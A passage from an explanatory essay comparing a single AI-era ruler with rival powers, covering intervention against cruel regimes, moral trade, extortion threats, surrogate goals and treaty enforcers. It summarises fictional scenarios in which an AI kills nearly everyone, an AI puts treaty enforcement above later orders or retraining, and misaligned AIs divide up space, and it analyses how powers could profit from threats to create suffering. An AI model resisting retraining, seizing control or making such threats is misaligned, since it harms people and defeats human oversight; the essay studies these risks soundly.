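| Chance that more than half of the world is under cruel rule | About 3 in a million | 5% |
| Average share of the world under cruel rule | 5% | 5% |

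Dividing the world among many powers makes it much more likely that at least one will be cruel, but almost impossible that all of them will be. The figure of 3 in a million assumes that the powers are independent. If they all used similar AI systems with the same hidden fault, they might all turn cruel together.

### What breaks the tie

The cruel power might be more likely than the others to win a contest for the world. If its chance is 30% rather than 10%, the expected value of a single ruler falls to 0.7 − 0.3*k*. In general, if the cruel power holds a share *s* of a divided world and has a probability *p* of becoming the sole ruler, division is better by (*p* − *s*)(1 + *k*). Division therefore wins whenever *p* is greater than *s*, however bad the cruelty is. With *k* at 9, the divided world is worth exactly 0, and a single ruler compares with it as follows:

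| Cruel power's chance of becoming sole ruler | Expected value of a single ruler |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 30% | −2.0 |

One reason to expect *p* to be greater than *s* is Herd's argument that the most vicious owner can strike first. Another is that fanatics have often taken power by coup or revolution, as Lenin and Mao did. They also tend to spend more on weapons. North Korea probably spends around 25% of its output on its armed forces and nuclear programme, whereas many European countries have often spent less than 2% on defence.

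But fanatics have handicaps too. They tend to regard each other as enemies and moderates as corrupt, so they find it hard to build broad coalitions. Dogma can also lead to bad strategy. The Islamic State defended Dabiq, a town of little military value, because of a prophecy about a final battle there. Nazi Germany drove out Jewish scientists, who then helped its enemies. Nazi Germany and imperial Japan both lost to coalitions. So history supports a larger *p* for fanatics trying to seize a state than for fanatical states trying to conquer the world. A single ruler could also come to power by agreement, and if the nine decent powers chose the ruler together, *p* might be close to zero.

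Diminishing returns can also break the tie. Suppose the value of good outcomes rises with the square root of the resources spent on them. The nine decent powers, with nine-tenths of the world's resources, are then certain to produce about 95% of the good that all the resources could, while a single ruler produces 90% on average. Division is therefore slightly better if the harm stays proportional to resources.

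The harm may also have diminishing returns, which would favour a single ruler. A power that wants to torment a fixed list of people might do all the harm it wants with a tenth of the world. If the world is divided, that harm is certain, and the result is 0.95 − *k*. With a single ruler, the harm has only a 10% chance of happening, and the result is 0.9 − 0.1*k*, which is better unless *k* is below about 0.05. This assumes that the victims live in the cruel power's domain or that it can make copies of them. Division protects enemies who live safely under another power.

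Giving special weight to avoiding atrocity can support either a single ruler or division. A single ruler is better if the aim is to have no domain of torture anywhere, because the chance of failure is 5%, compared with 40% under division. If the aim is to avoid a world with no refuge from torture, division is far better. The choice depends on whether a wholly cruel world is much more than ten times as bad as one that is a tenth cruel.

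### Eggs in more than one basket

Bostrom also argues for division on the grounds that if a single ruler turns bad, the whole civilisation turns bad. A bad state among many also faces pressures that a bad singleton does not. Other states may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and technology from elsewhere may reach it. The example of happier societies may also inspire reform or revolution.

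History so far makes this a strong argument for division. The worst regimes of the last century either fell to foreign armies, as Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge did, or became less violent after their leaders died, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin. None fell to a popular uprising while it was at its worst.

AI could remove most of these pressures. A digital mind cannot emigrate if its owner controls the computer it runs on. A ruler with automated police and workers has less to fear from people inspired by a neighbour's example. A founder could stay in power indefinitely through digital copies or a longer life. A power whose economy lags is also safe from faster-growing neighbours if defence is easy enough. North Korea produces only about $30 billion a year, but it can threaten enormous damage to any attacker. If attack were easier, the decent powers could free the captives, but the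 cruel power could also conquer the decent powers more easily.

### When a few good AIs are enough

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein instead consider whether people would survive. Suppose each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would be on humanity's side. Even that minority might protect people, much as small states gain influence by joining coalitions.

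The result depends on how many friends are enough. With ten AIs whose values are independent, the chances are:

| Friendly AIs needed to protect humanity | Chance of having that many among ten |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 65% |
| At least 2 | 26% |
| At least 3 | 7% |

If it takes three friendly AIs to keep humanity safe, ten AIs are slightly worse than one when each has a 10% chance of being friendly. In a very large population, the proportion of friendly AIs will almost certainly be close to 10%, so humanity's safety depends almost entirely on whether 10% is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who only tentatively prefer several AIs, also concede that people could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs. If such wars were likely enough, a single AI might be safer, even with only a 10% chance of being friendly.

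A population of AIs large enough to be sure of including friends of humanity is also likely to include some that want people to suffer, if such AIs arise at all. If 1 in 100 AIs were cruel, the chance of having at least one would be 10% among ten AIs and 63% among 100. So having more AIs could raise both the chance that humanity survives and the chance that some minds live in torment.

Carlsmith doubts that dividing the universe among several powers helps much if none of them has your values. If you don't care about paperclips, staples or drawing pins, a universe divided among AIs that want each of these is no better than one filled with paperclips by a single AI. He has looked for reasons why a balance of power might still produce something good. Rivals might stop each other from pursuing their goals to extremes, or their interaction might produce something healthier than any of them intended.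 He hasn't yet found a strong version of either idea.

His doubt is mostly about losing what is good, since a universe of office supplies contains little of value but needn't contain suffering. Merely indifferent powers would still change the comparison. Suppose one of ten equal powers is good, one is cruel, and eight create nothing of value. The divided world is worth 0.1 − 0.1*k*, and so, on average, is a world under one ruler drawn by lot from the ten. Either is worse than an empty world if *k* is above 1, whereas with nine good powers, *k* had to be above 9. The eight would also have little reason to help the cruel power's victims.

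### How different moral views judge the outcome

Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, would accept the formulas above and ask how large *k* is. If the worst suffering is about as bad as the greatest happiness is good, *k* is about 1, and a world with one cruel power in ten is worth 0.8. They could regret the cruel domain and still consider the peace well worth having. They would reach the opposite conclusion if a mind could suffer much more intensely than it could be happy, or if producing suffering took far fewer resources than producing happiness.

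Suffering-focused views give priority to preventing suffering, especially the most extreme kind. On the strictest of these views, the good lives in the other nine domains can't compensate for the torment in the tenth, so the divided world is bad for any *k* above zero. However, someone who counts only expected suffering still finds the two options equal, at 0.1*k* each, and needs one of the tie-breakers to choose between them, as a utilitarian does.

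On a rights-based view, what matters is the complaint each person could make. The captives can object that nobody may use them this way, and the happiness of people elsewhere doesn't answer that objection. But this doesn't settle whether a lottery for the whole world is fairer than dividing it. If the cruel power already holds its captives, a lottery gives them a 90% chance of rescue and everyone else a 10% chance of becoming captives too. Division gives the captives no chance of rescue but spares everyone else that risk. People in the nine decent domains could reasonably object to a lottery they hadn't consented to, and the captives could reasonably object to division on the same grounds.

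Sotala and Gloor argue that preventing suffering risks is a common interest of many value systems. That seems right, since all three views condemn the cruel domain. They disagree about how much good elsewhere could make up for it and about what the other powers may do to end it.

### Whether others may step in

The usual argument against intervention is that a people should govern itself. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that a people unable to win its freedom by its own efforts would probably not keep it for long if foreigners provided it. This argument does little to protect a cruel power, because its captives don't govern themselves, and a mind that its owner can pause or edit has no chance to win its own freedom. The political philosopher Michael Walzer broadly defended Mill's position in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) but made an exception for massacre and enslavement.

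A just cause isn't enough to justify an intervention, because it can leave the world worse off. Suppose the nine decent powers attack the cruel one. If they win, the world's value rises from 0.9 − 0.1*k* to 1, a gain of 0.1(1 + *k*). If the cruel power conquers everyone instead, the value falls to −*k*, a loss of 0.9(1 + *k*). The factor of 1 + *k* cancels, so even if the fighting did no damage, the attack would be worthwhile only if it was more than nine times as likely to free the captives as to give the cruel power the whole world. The ratio is the same for someone who counts only suffering. If the cruel power holds 1% of the world, the ratio is 99 to 1, although such a small power would also be much less likely to win.

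The amount of damage that would be acceptable in the war, on the other hand, depends on *k*. Suppose the attack has a 50% chance of success and no chance of ending in a cruel victory. If *k* is 9, the attack is worthwhile as long as the war does less than 0.5 in damage, a limit equal to more than half of all the good in the nine decent domains. If *k* is 1, the limit is 0.1, or about a ninth of that good. A rights-based view would add a restriction, because the attackers would be killing people who had done nothing wrong, perhaps including some of the captives.

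Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia drove the Khmer Rouge from the capital in January 1979, ending one of the worst mass killings of the century and saving a great many lives. Vietnam had acted largely because of attacks on its border. Although the invasion succeeded, China, an ally of the Khmer Rouge, invaded northern Vietnam the next month, and the United Nations continued to seat the Khmer Rouge's representatives. Neither Vietnam nor Cambodia had nuclear weapons, and the Khmer Rouge's army collapsed within weeks, whereas a cruel AI power with secure weapons would be much harder to defeat.

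A general permission to intervene would also endanger powers that were not cruel. A power that considered meat farming an atrocity could claim a right to invade almost any country today. An ambitious power could accuse a rival of cruelty as a pretext for taking its territory. The permission would therefore have to cover only acts that nearly all the powers condemned and could verify, so they would face the problem of agreeing on enforceable bans.

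Even if intervention were justified, the other powers might not attempt it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives several reasons. People often dislike meddling in foreign countries, or fear that others will call them intolerant. They may not believe that digital minds can suffer. They may also need the cruel power's help against someone else, as Britain and the United States needed Stalin's against Hitler. But the essay also warns against trying to strip fanatics of all power whatever the consequences, since that would risk war.

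The decent powers would be justified in using force against a cruel one when the captives' suffering is extreme, the evidence is good and the odds are favourable enough. It is harder to show that they have a duty to. A duty to rescue is usually weaker when the rescuer has to risk everything, and here the risk would fall on billions of people who had no say in the decision. The duty to take less dangerous steps is much stronger. A power could take in refugees and refuse to sell the cruel power computers or digital minds. It could also pay for the captives' release, though a cruel power could exploit this by threatening to hurt the captives more.

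A would-be tyrant is also easier to stop before he controls an AI power with strong defences. Althaus and Baumann recommend developing tests for malevolent traits that a clever person can't fake, and using them to screen candidates for positions of great power. No such test exists, and experienced politicians have misjudged people badly. Truman thought Stalin would stand by his agreements, years after Stalin's worst purges. A government that goes to war based on such judgements could easily attack the wrong power. Screening candidates and securing AI systems against theft are safer early measures, because a mistake would lose somebody their job or a company some money rather than start a war.

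## Threats and trade between powers with different values

Even if nobody can safely attack a cruel power, a compassionate neighbour can still pay it to free its captives. Both can gain by their own standards, even though they disagree completely about what matters. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as an exchange that each party thinks improves the world or helps that party meet its obligations. In an example from the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *moral trade*, Paul becomes a vegetarian, which Greg wants, and in return Greg gives 1% of his income to charities that fight poverty, which Paul wants.

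Powers could end a lot of suffering through trade while giving up little. Suppose an indifferent power keeps digital workers in misery because painless methods would use 1 more unit of its resources. Its neighbour considers the misery as bad as losing 50 units, and offers 8 units to end it. If the indifferent power accepts, it gains 7 units and its neighbour gains the equivalent of 42.

### Getting more from the same resources

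In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a hopeful case for such deals on a much larger scale. They doubt that most people will ever agree on the right values, even with superintelligent advisers. But people who disagree often want different things from the universe, and when they do, they can divide it in a way that suits them all.

In one of the essay's examples, some people want a good version of ordinary human life, and others want as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy within reach. To put numbers on this, suppose the first power gets 99% of what it values from the Milky Way and 1% from everywhere else. The second values all galaxies equally, and there are billions of them. The table gives the share of its ideal future that each would get:

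| | First power | Second power |
|---|---|---|
| No trade, and each owns half of every galaxy | 50% | 50% |
| No trade, and the second owns a tenth of every galaxy | 90% | 10% |
| The first takes the Milky Way and the second takes the rest | 99% | Almost 100% |

Even the power that starts with a tenth can end up with nearly everything it wants, because the first power cares little about distant galaxies. But the first power might offer less, since the second would gain by selling its tenth of the Milky Way even for a few extra galaxies. The outcome depends on how well each side bargains.

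Trade is also easier if powers differ over how soon they want resources, how much risk they accept or which kinds of star system they prefer. If both want as much as possible of everything, they would need what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a hybrid good, something that serves both sets of values at once. Suppose one power wants its citizens to be blissful, the other wants them to be wise, and each owns half the resources. If they work separately, each gets 50% of what it could have achieved with all the resources. A society that is both blissful and wise might be 90% as good as the ideal on either view, and then both powers would gain by building it everywhere. If it were only 40% as good, they would do better to work separately.

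Small disagreements can be harder to trade over than large ones. Two powers that each want to fill the universe with worship of a different god have little to offer each other. Either could more easily trade with a power that cared mainly about preserving nature.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to make moral trade much easier, because AI delegates could search for deals with almost no effort and write contracts that neither side could break. They think the most likely route to a future at least half as good as the best feasible one is for some people to acquire good values and trade with the rest. Even so, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at only 5–10% of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of below 1%.

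Trade also can't promote values that no power holds. If every owner wants only office supplies, as in Carlsmith's example, nobody will bargain for anything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse count concentrated power as an obstacle because a small group of owners is less likely to include anyone with good values.

### Goods that no power would pay for alone

Several powers may all value the same thing, such as happy lives in distant galaxies, while each cares more about its own projects. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) calls such a thing a moral public good. In its example, a million people own a galaxy each. Each person values a galaxy spent on their own private project, such as simulations of themselves, a thousand times as much as a galaxy full of happy strangers, and doesn't value anyone else's private project at all.

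Suppose a million powers each own one galaxy, and each values a galaxy at 1,000 if it is spent on its own private project and at 1 if it is spent on a shared good. Left to themselves, they would all spend everything on their private projects. If they all switched to the shared good, each would give up 1,000 and get a million, making it a thousand times better off by its own standards. Two powers that build a hybrid good can at most double what they get, because each already gets half of the maximum by working alone.

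The gain is much smaller in a world with few powers. With five equal powers, switching to a shared good benefits them only if each values it more than a fifth as much as its private projects. Five rather selfish powers might therefore fill distant galaxies with monuments to their rulers, even if every ruler would slightly prefer happy strangers to another ruler's monument.

One advantage of having few powers is that they can reach an agreement more easily. In the example with a million owners, anyone who secretly keeps a private project gains 1,000 and loses only 1, so everyone is tempted to free-ride. A contract that takes effect only if all of them sign would remove the temptation, but a single missing signature would void it. If each owner had a one in a million chance of accidentally failing to sign, the contract would succeed only 37% of the time. With five powers, it would almost never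 fail for that reason. A contract that needs only 90% to sign is less fragile, but then nearly everyone can hope that enough others will sign without them.

Forethought points out that a power expecting such a deal could also free-ride by altering its AI to stop caring about the shared good. The organisers would then have no reason to include that power, and it could keep its money while the others paid for what it used to want. Forethought therefore thinks government taxation is more reliable than voluntary contracts.

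Cooperation might also serve a shared goal that is terrible. For example, if most powers wanted wrongdoers to suffer far more than they deserve, cooperation would produce more of that suffering. Forethought considers this possible but doesn't expect such cases to outweigh the benefits of cooperation, because most people's values aren't directly opposed.

### When an offer becomes a threat

A power that pays to end suffering also gives others a reason to create it. Once the compassionate neighbour has paid 8 to free the digital workers, another power could spend 1 on the means to create equally miserable minds, then demand 8 not to create them. Like the first power, it would make a profit of 7. The neighbour gained 42 from the first trade, but it would lose 8 on this one just to keep things as they were.

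The two cases differ in whether the suffering would have existed if nobody had been willing to offer something to prevent it. Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Counterfactual Trust* raises a milder form of this problem for ordinary moral trades. Someone who promises to do a good deed in exchange for a donation might have done it anyway, in which case the donation didn't cause the deed. An indifferent power has a similar reason to claim that it was always going to create the suffering, and outsiders might have no way to check.

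In a value-destroying threat, one party threatens to bring about what another most abhors unless the other gives something up. A power could make such a threat without being cruel. For example, one that wants only paperclips might threaten to torture digital minds because another power would give up metal to prevent it. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied these threats in depth, and that researchers have published little about them, partly because learning about them might make someone more likely to make one.

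A power whose threat is refused usually gains nothing directly by carrying it out. It may do so anyway to make others believe its next threat, or because it has built an AI that automatically follows through. Harm then results whenever the target mistakes the threat for a bluff, much as hidden information causes war in Fearon's bargaining model.

Suppose a power makes 100 threats. Each costs it 1 to prepare and demands a payment of 8 to prevent a harm that the target rates at 50. The targets pay 98 times, and the power carries out the other two threats. It collects 784 and makes a profit of 684. The targets lose 784 in payments and another 100 in harm, an average harm of 1 per threat. The payments move resources from one owner to another, but the harm benefits nobody unless the threatener wants suffering for its own sake.

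### Why compassionate powers are the easiest targets

A power that rates the threatened harm at 50 does better to give up 8 than to refuse if it thinks the threatener is more than 16% likely to follow through. A power that rates the same harm at 5 would never give in. One that rates it at 500 would give in even if it thought the chance was only 2%, so an unconvincing bluff can succeed against it. A threatener would therefore target the power that cares most about the harm.

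Military defences give little protection, because the threatener can create the suffering inside its own borders. The compassionate power may also be unwilling to threaten similar suffering in return. It could threaten to destroy what the other side values, but MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that, with the same resources, threats to cause harm generally give more leverage than threats to destroy or withhold something good.

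Extortion could therefore make compassion a competitive disadvantage even if no one ever carried out a threat. A power that grows by 9% a year but pays out 8% of its wealth each year has net growth of about 1%. A rival growing by 10% would double its relative strength about every eight years. Such payments would erode compassionate values much faster than the voluntary spending described earlier, and they might go to the powers with the worst aims.

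When several powers share a value, such as preventing the same suffering, one threat can also put pressure on all of them. Forethought doesn't think this would cancel the benefits of cooperation for most of them. It might for a power that cares mainly about preventing the worst outcomes, because that power bears the risk and gets less of the benefit.

### How a good future could become worse than nothing

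Few threats would have to be carried out to ruin the future, if suffering counts for much more than happiness. Suppose the powers spend 1% of all resources on executed threats and the remaining 99% as well as possible. If a unit of resources can do as much harm as good, the future is still worth 98% of the maximum. If it can do 100 times as much harm as good, the future is worse than an empty universe. MacAskill uses these two cases, and the arithmetic extends to others:

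| Harm per unit of resources, compared with the most good a unit could do | Value of the future if 1% goes on executed threats | Share that would cancel all the good |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 98% | 50% |
| 10 times | 89% | 9% |
| 100 times | −1% | 1% |

MacAskill roughly estimates, in draft work, that suffering deserves about four to ten times as much weight as happiness. With that weighting, and if the two take equal resources to produce, executed threats on this scale would eliminate 5–11% of the future's potential value. The loss would be enormous, but the future would still be well worth having. The more extreme result requires a strongly suffering-focused view, or a way to produce suffering with far fewer resources than happiness.

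Some people think there is a limit to how much good a future can contain but no limit to how bad it can get. On this view, with a whole universe of resources, the good would reach its limit while each further executed threat made things worse, so even a tiny share of resources spent on carrying out threats could eventually outweigh everything good.

Nobody has evidence that carrying out threats would take up as much as 1% of resources. If powers carried out only 2% of their threats, they would have to commit half of all resources to threats to reach that level, although they could use the same resources for one threat after another. The danger is serious because the possible harm is so large, even if it is unlikely.

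### Refusing to pay

The simplest defence is to refuse every demand. A threatener that knows this in advance has no reason to make the threat, since it would lose 1 and gain nothing. But if the threat is made anyway, refusing can be worse than giving in. With the earlier numbers, a target that usually gives in loses 8.84 per threat on average, whereas one that always refuses loses 50 if the threatener always follows through. Refusing is then better only if it prevents more than about 82% of the threats.

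If the target cares only about the suffering and not about its own resources, refusal has to prevent even more threats to be worthwhile. Paying leads to an average harm of 1 per threat, so refusal reduces the total harm only if it prevents more than 98% of threats. A power could therefore protect its wealth by refusing and still make the victims worse off.

The policy also needs a way to recognise threats. A power that never paid others to reduce suffering would be hard to extort, but it would also miss trades that helped everyone. If it paid to reduce only suffering that already existed, others might create some early to qualify for payment. It could refuse to pay to reduce any suffering that began after it announced the policy, but then it could not pay to help new victims whose suffering was not created to extract money.

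### Giving threateners something else to threaten

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018), by Tobias Baumann, suggests a way to make threats harmless even when they are carried out. A power would give its AI a pointless dislike, called a surrogate goal, such as a dislike of platinum spheres exactly 42.82 centimetres across. The AI would take a threat to build such a sphere as seriously as a threat to torture people. If threateners then switched to the sphere, the worst result of a failed negotiation would be that someone built one, and nobody would be tortured.

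In the earlier example, the power might rate the sphere at 51 and the torture at 50. It would still pay 8 as often as before, and the threatener would still follow through 2% of the time. But by the power's original values, the average harm from each threat would fall from 1 to almost nothing. As Baumann acknowledges, the power could still lose resources to extortion, so it would need other defences too.

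According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it the following year. Yudkowsky independently thought of something similar.

A surrogate goal works only if threateners prefer to target it. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann identifies private information as one of the main obstacles, since each side may misjudge how attractive the two threats are to the other. Suppose torture takes 1 unit of a threatener's resources and building the sphere takes 3. The threatener will keep threatening torture unless threatening to build the sphere brings in at least 2 units more. The target could make the AI hate the sphere more, but then threateners could demand larger payments. The threatener must also believe the AI really has the new dislike. A power that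 wants people to suffer for its own reasons would have no interest in building a sphere instead.

### Safer ways to fail

Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer later generalized the idea to safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they began with. The parties don't have to agree on what a fair deal would be.

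DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) gives simulated war as another example. Two powers agree in advance that if their talks fail, they will simulate a war and accept the result. In the earlier example of a $100 prize, a real war is worth $30 to each side. A simulated war with the same odds would be worth $50 to each, because neither would bear the cost of fighting. The simulation would have to leave out any minds that could suffer, or it would create some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

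Making a failure to agree less harmful can make the parties greedier, as insurance can make people careless. A power that used to demand 50% might demand 70% if the worst result was a simulated defeat. Its rival would then have reason to stay out of the agreement. DiGiovanni proposes that each power make the same demands as if the other hadn't joined, and be able to prove it. The powers could also disagree about which improvement to adopt. One might prefer a simulated war and the other a coin toss, depending on which gave each a better chance of winning.

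A developer could also rule out these defences by accident. DiGiovanni imagines a developer that, as a precaution, forbids its AI to change its goals without human approval. If a war killed the humans who could approve a surrogate goal, the AI could not adopt one when it most needed to.

### Racing to commit first

Verified commitments could help powers trade and resist extortion. For example, an AI could promise to cooperate only if the other side had committed to do the same. But a power could also commit itself to a demand.

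Suppose two parties have to divide $10 and get nothing if they disagree. If one irrevocably commits to taking $9, the other does better to accept $1 than to refuse. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warned that this could lead both to commit as soon as possible, before they have thought carefully. He was concerned with agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore whether their choice results from earlier bullying. A power known to reject unfair demands, even when that leaves it worse off, would gain more by waiting, as long as its rivals shared its view of what was unfair.

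The danger is that both sides commit before either knows what the other has done. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs each bind a successor to demand 60% of the same resource, and each learns too late that the other has done the same. Suppose it takes a week to verify a commitment. If each power commits at a random time within ten weeks, there is a 19% chance that they commit less than a week apart, so neither can react. If both rush to commit within the first two weeks, the chance rises to 75%.

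One possible remedy is to require a delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each power can see the others' commitments and withdraw its own. This works only if the powers can't make secret commitments that take effect immediately. They might also try to exploit the rules, for instance by revealing a new demand at the last moment.

### Punishment by other powers

Other powers could make extortion unprofitable by punishing it, perhaps by cutting off the threatener's trade or taking some of its territory. The threatener in the earlier example profits by 6.84 per threat on average. If the others have a 50% chance of identifying it, they would have to impose a loss of about 14 each time they do to remove that profit.

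Punishing powers that make threats is a public good, so each power would be tempted to leave it to others. The threatener could also threaten anyone who tried to punish it. Punishers who cared more about the possible victims would be more likely to back down. The best enforcers might therefore be powers that were indifferent to those victims but wanted to discourage threats against things they valued themselves.

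### Whether greater intelligence would help

Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, is about how powerful AI systems could avoid catastrophic failures of cooperation. The Center on Long-Term Risk says in its *Research* overview that the agenda still influences its work.

More intelligent powers would make fewer careless mistakes. They could estimate more accurately what the others stood to lose, find more trades and design better contracts. If both sides could predict exactly how a confrontation would end, neither would have reason to start one that left it worse off.

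But an intelligent power still lacks any information its rival has successfully hidden, and the two may still disagree about what is fair. Two brilliant negotiators could each demand 60% of the resources because one thinks the side with more people should get more and the other thinks the side that produced more should. Work published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2026 argues that the common assumption that bargainers reach an equilibrium is confused and hinders research on safe Pareto improvements. Two powers facing a new problem may have no shared experience from which to learn what the other expects.

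DiGiovanni thinks it is likely, but not overwhelmingly likely, that AIs advanced enough to cause a catastrophe would use safe Pareto improvements without special encouragement. An early mistake might prevent wiser successors from using them. He reports that, in his group's informal experience, current models mostly reason poorly about the subject. This is weak evidence about much more capable systems, but it is some reason not to let current models make permanent commitments.

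Greater intelligence could also increase the harm each threat would do. If it cut the share of threats carried out from 2% to 0.2% but made each one ten times as harmful, the expected harm per threat would not change. Greater intelligence therefore seems likely to make failures rarer, but it may not reduce the total damage they do.

### Threats inside a singleton

A singleton with a single set of values would have nobody of similar power to threaten it, but it would also have nobody to trade with, so any value it lacked would probably disappear. Forethought illustrates this loss with a model in which ten billion people own $100 trillion, and each cares five billion times as much about private projects as about a shared good. They would spend $99 trillion on the shared good if they could coordinate and nothing if they couldn't. A single owner with the same preferences would also spend nothing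 on it.

How much is spent on shared goods depends on what the owners want. A dictator whose private wishes were easy to satisfy might spend almost everything on shared goods, while ten billion people could spend much more on their own wishes first. People today also tend to give a fairly fixed share of their income to good causes, however much those causes achieve. If that continued, neither coordination nor the number of owners would make much difference.

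A singleton could instead be a world government with many groups beneath it, and those groups might still threaten each other. Most countries already punish blackmail, but MacAskill notes that their laws don't exclude every value-destroying threat, which suggests that such threats may be hard to define objectively. In many places, a farmer could legally announce that he will build a larger pig farm unless an animal charity buys his land. A world government could remove this threat by banning the suffering itself, but only if those in charge cared enough about the victims to pass and enforce the ban.

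Such a government would have one clear advantage over rival powers, because it could inspect any computer and stop a threat before anyone carried it out. Rivals with strong defences could inspect each other's computers only by consent, and an agreement to ban such threats would depend on that consent. However, a majority could also use the government to ban things that only a minority valued, or threaten to ban them unless the minority gave something up.

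## Shared limits without a single ruler

Rival powers could agree to inspect one another without merging into one government. Each would keep its territory, laws and aims, and together they would enforce a short list of bans on conquest, weapons that could ruin everyone, torture, and threats of torture.

In the earlier example of ten equal powers, one of them cruel, the divided world was worth 0.9 − 0.1*k*, where *k* measures how bad the cruelty is. A ban on torture that worked perfectly and had no downsides would raise the value to 0.9, however large *k* is. The nine decent powers could keep living differently and trading with one another, and if the ban on conquest held, they could spend less on keeping up with their rivals. The list of limits is also short enough that powers with little else in common might accept it. But the limits would be hard to enforce without creating the single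 ruler the arrangement is meant to avoid.

### Kant, Nozick and Wendt

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a federation of free states that would end war among its members without power to coerce them. He thought reason called for a world republic but expected states to refuse one. He also feared that a single world monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He hoped republics would keep the peace because citizens who have to fight and pay for a war are slow to agree to one.

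That hope is weaker for AI powers. Citizens bear less of the burden of war when robots do the fighting, and an AI system that acts for itself has no citizens. Kant would also have left a cruel power alone, since he opposed forcible interference in another state's constitution and government. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, Ramsahoye (2026) finds a similar principle in the United Nations Charter, which keeps the organisation out of essentially domestic matters. The Charter makes an exception when the Security Council acts against a threat to peace, but torture inside sealed borders might not threaten peace elsewhere.

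In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that people differ too much for one kind of community to suit them all, so a good society would be a framework within which people could found many kinds. Because members could leave, a community could impose rules on them that Nozick would not allow a state to impose. A central authority would stop communities from attacking one another, settle disputes and protect the right to leave.

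AI could make the right to leave useless. Ramsahoye describes states that use AI to screen every message crossing their borders, or that create people who never want to leave. He would therefore protect a community from interference only if people could enter and leave it freely, and would consider targeted, non-violent intervention against a regime that trapped its members. Even these measures may not help a digital mind whose owner has designed it to stay, so the powers would need to ban torture directly.

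The political scientist Alexander Wendt thought that only a common authority would last. In "Why a World State Is Inevitable" (2003), he predicted a world state within 100 to 200 years. He argued that people and states fight for recognition as equals, and that increasingly destructive weapons make it more dangerous for the strong to refuse this recognition. States would first accept one another's right to exist and later defend one another against attack. But a state that can withdraw its recognition at will leaves the others insecure, so states would eventually give a common authority the final say over organised violence. States could keep their own cultures, economies and local politics, and the authority wouldn't need a single world army.

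Wendt's world state is close to this arrangement, but his reasons for expecting it may not carry over to AI. In his account, the strong recognize the weak partly because the weak can hurt them if they refuse. A power that could quickly disarm everyone else would lack that reason, and an intelligence explosion might produce such a power long before the end of his 100-year timeline.

### Who would enforce the rules

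In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered whether several powers might unite by treaty after advanced AI arrives. They would save what they spent on arming against one another, and could set up an agency to detect violations and enforce the treaty. AI would make monitoring cheaper. If the members could check the agency's motives, they might trust it more than they trusted each other, though they would also have to make sure nobody was secretly building something to defeat it. They would bargain over their shares, and the bargaining could fail even if a deal would benefit every member.

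*AI 2027* contains a fictional version of such an agency. In one ending, the United States and China have both built robot armies by 2029. Their AI systems propose a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, meant to help both countries and everyone else flourish. Each country replaces its old AI with Consensus-1 while international monitors watch. The deal sets no fixed shares and needs no penalties, because no other AI is left to defy the new one. But Consensus-1 is a compromise between the two old systems' own goals, and it kills nearly everyone the following year. In the scenario's other ending, a jointly designed AI prioritizes enforcing the treaty over any later orders or attempts to retrain it.

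In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a 2026 scenario written with the same team, three AI systems divide up space. One, which serves the United States and its allies, would probably win a war against the other two, but it settles for 25% to avoid the deaths and the risk of losing everything. The others, which have alien goals, take 50% and 25%. The three design an enforcer that has to run on most of the world's AI chips. Factories need almost a year to make enough chips that can run only the enforcer. Until then, governments shut down about 90% of AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so nobody can train a new system. They hope to keep undeclared computing below 5% of the total. One reader suggested in the comments that the enforcer's robotic police would deal with anyone who took more than their share.

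An enforcer could also do much less, like Bostrom's machine that only guarantees security. It would enforce the four bans and otherwise leave each power alone with whatever it held when it signed. If it found a breach, it would stop the torture or destroy the weapon without taking any territory. The powers would have to verify that the enforcer had no other aims and that it could inspect every large computer, since a torture chamber might be a program running on ordinary chips. They would be free to do almost anything but would lose their privacy, which would be easier to accept if the enforcer reported only breaches.

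The powers might instead enforce the limits themselves. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers a deal in which the United States and China fix their shares of future resources before either knows who would otherwise win everything. They could enforce it by growing in proportion, with each retaliating if the other grows too fast. This works only if each can observe the other's strength, neither can win with a single violation, and both care enough about the future.

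Each side could also give an AI system the means to damage its own country if that country broke the deal, though the other side might struggle to verify what the system would do. Forethought's remaining options are a joint military force run by AI and a gradual merger like the European Union's, which made its members more dependent on one another. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

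Proposals for the next few years are more modest. A draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, outlined in its *Summary*, would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and cover every cluster at least as powerful as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A council, at first just the United States and China, would have to approve inspections unanimously. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the team behind *AI 2027*, recommends a verified American and Chinese ban on runaway intelligence explosions, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would have companies in several countries develop AI over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Inspectors can count chips and look for large training runs, so these limits should be easier to verify than a ban on torture.

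### Whether the enforcer is already a singleton

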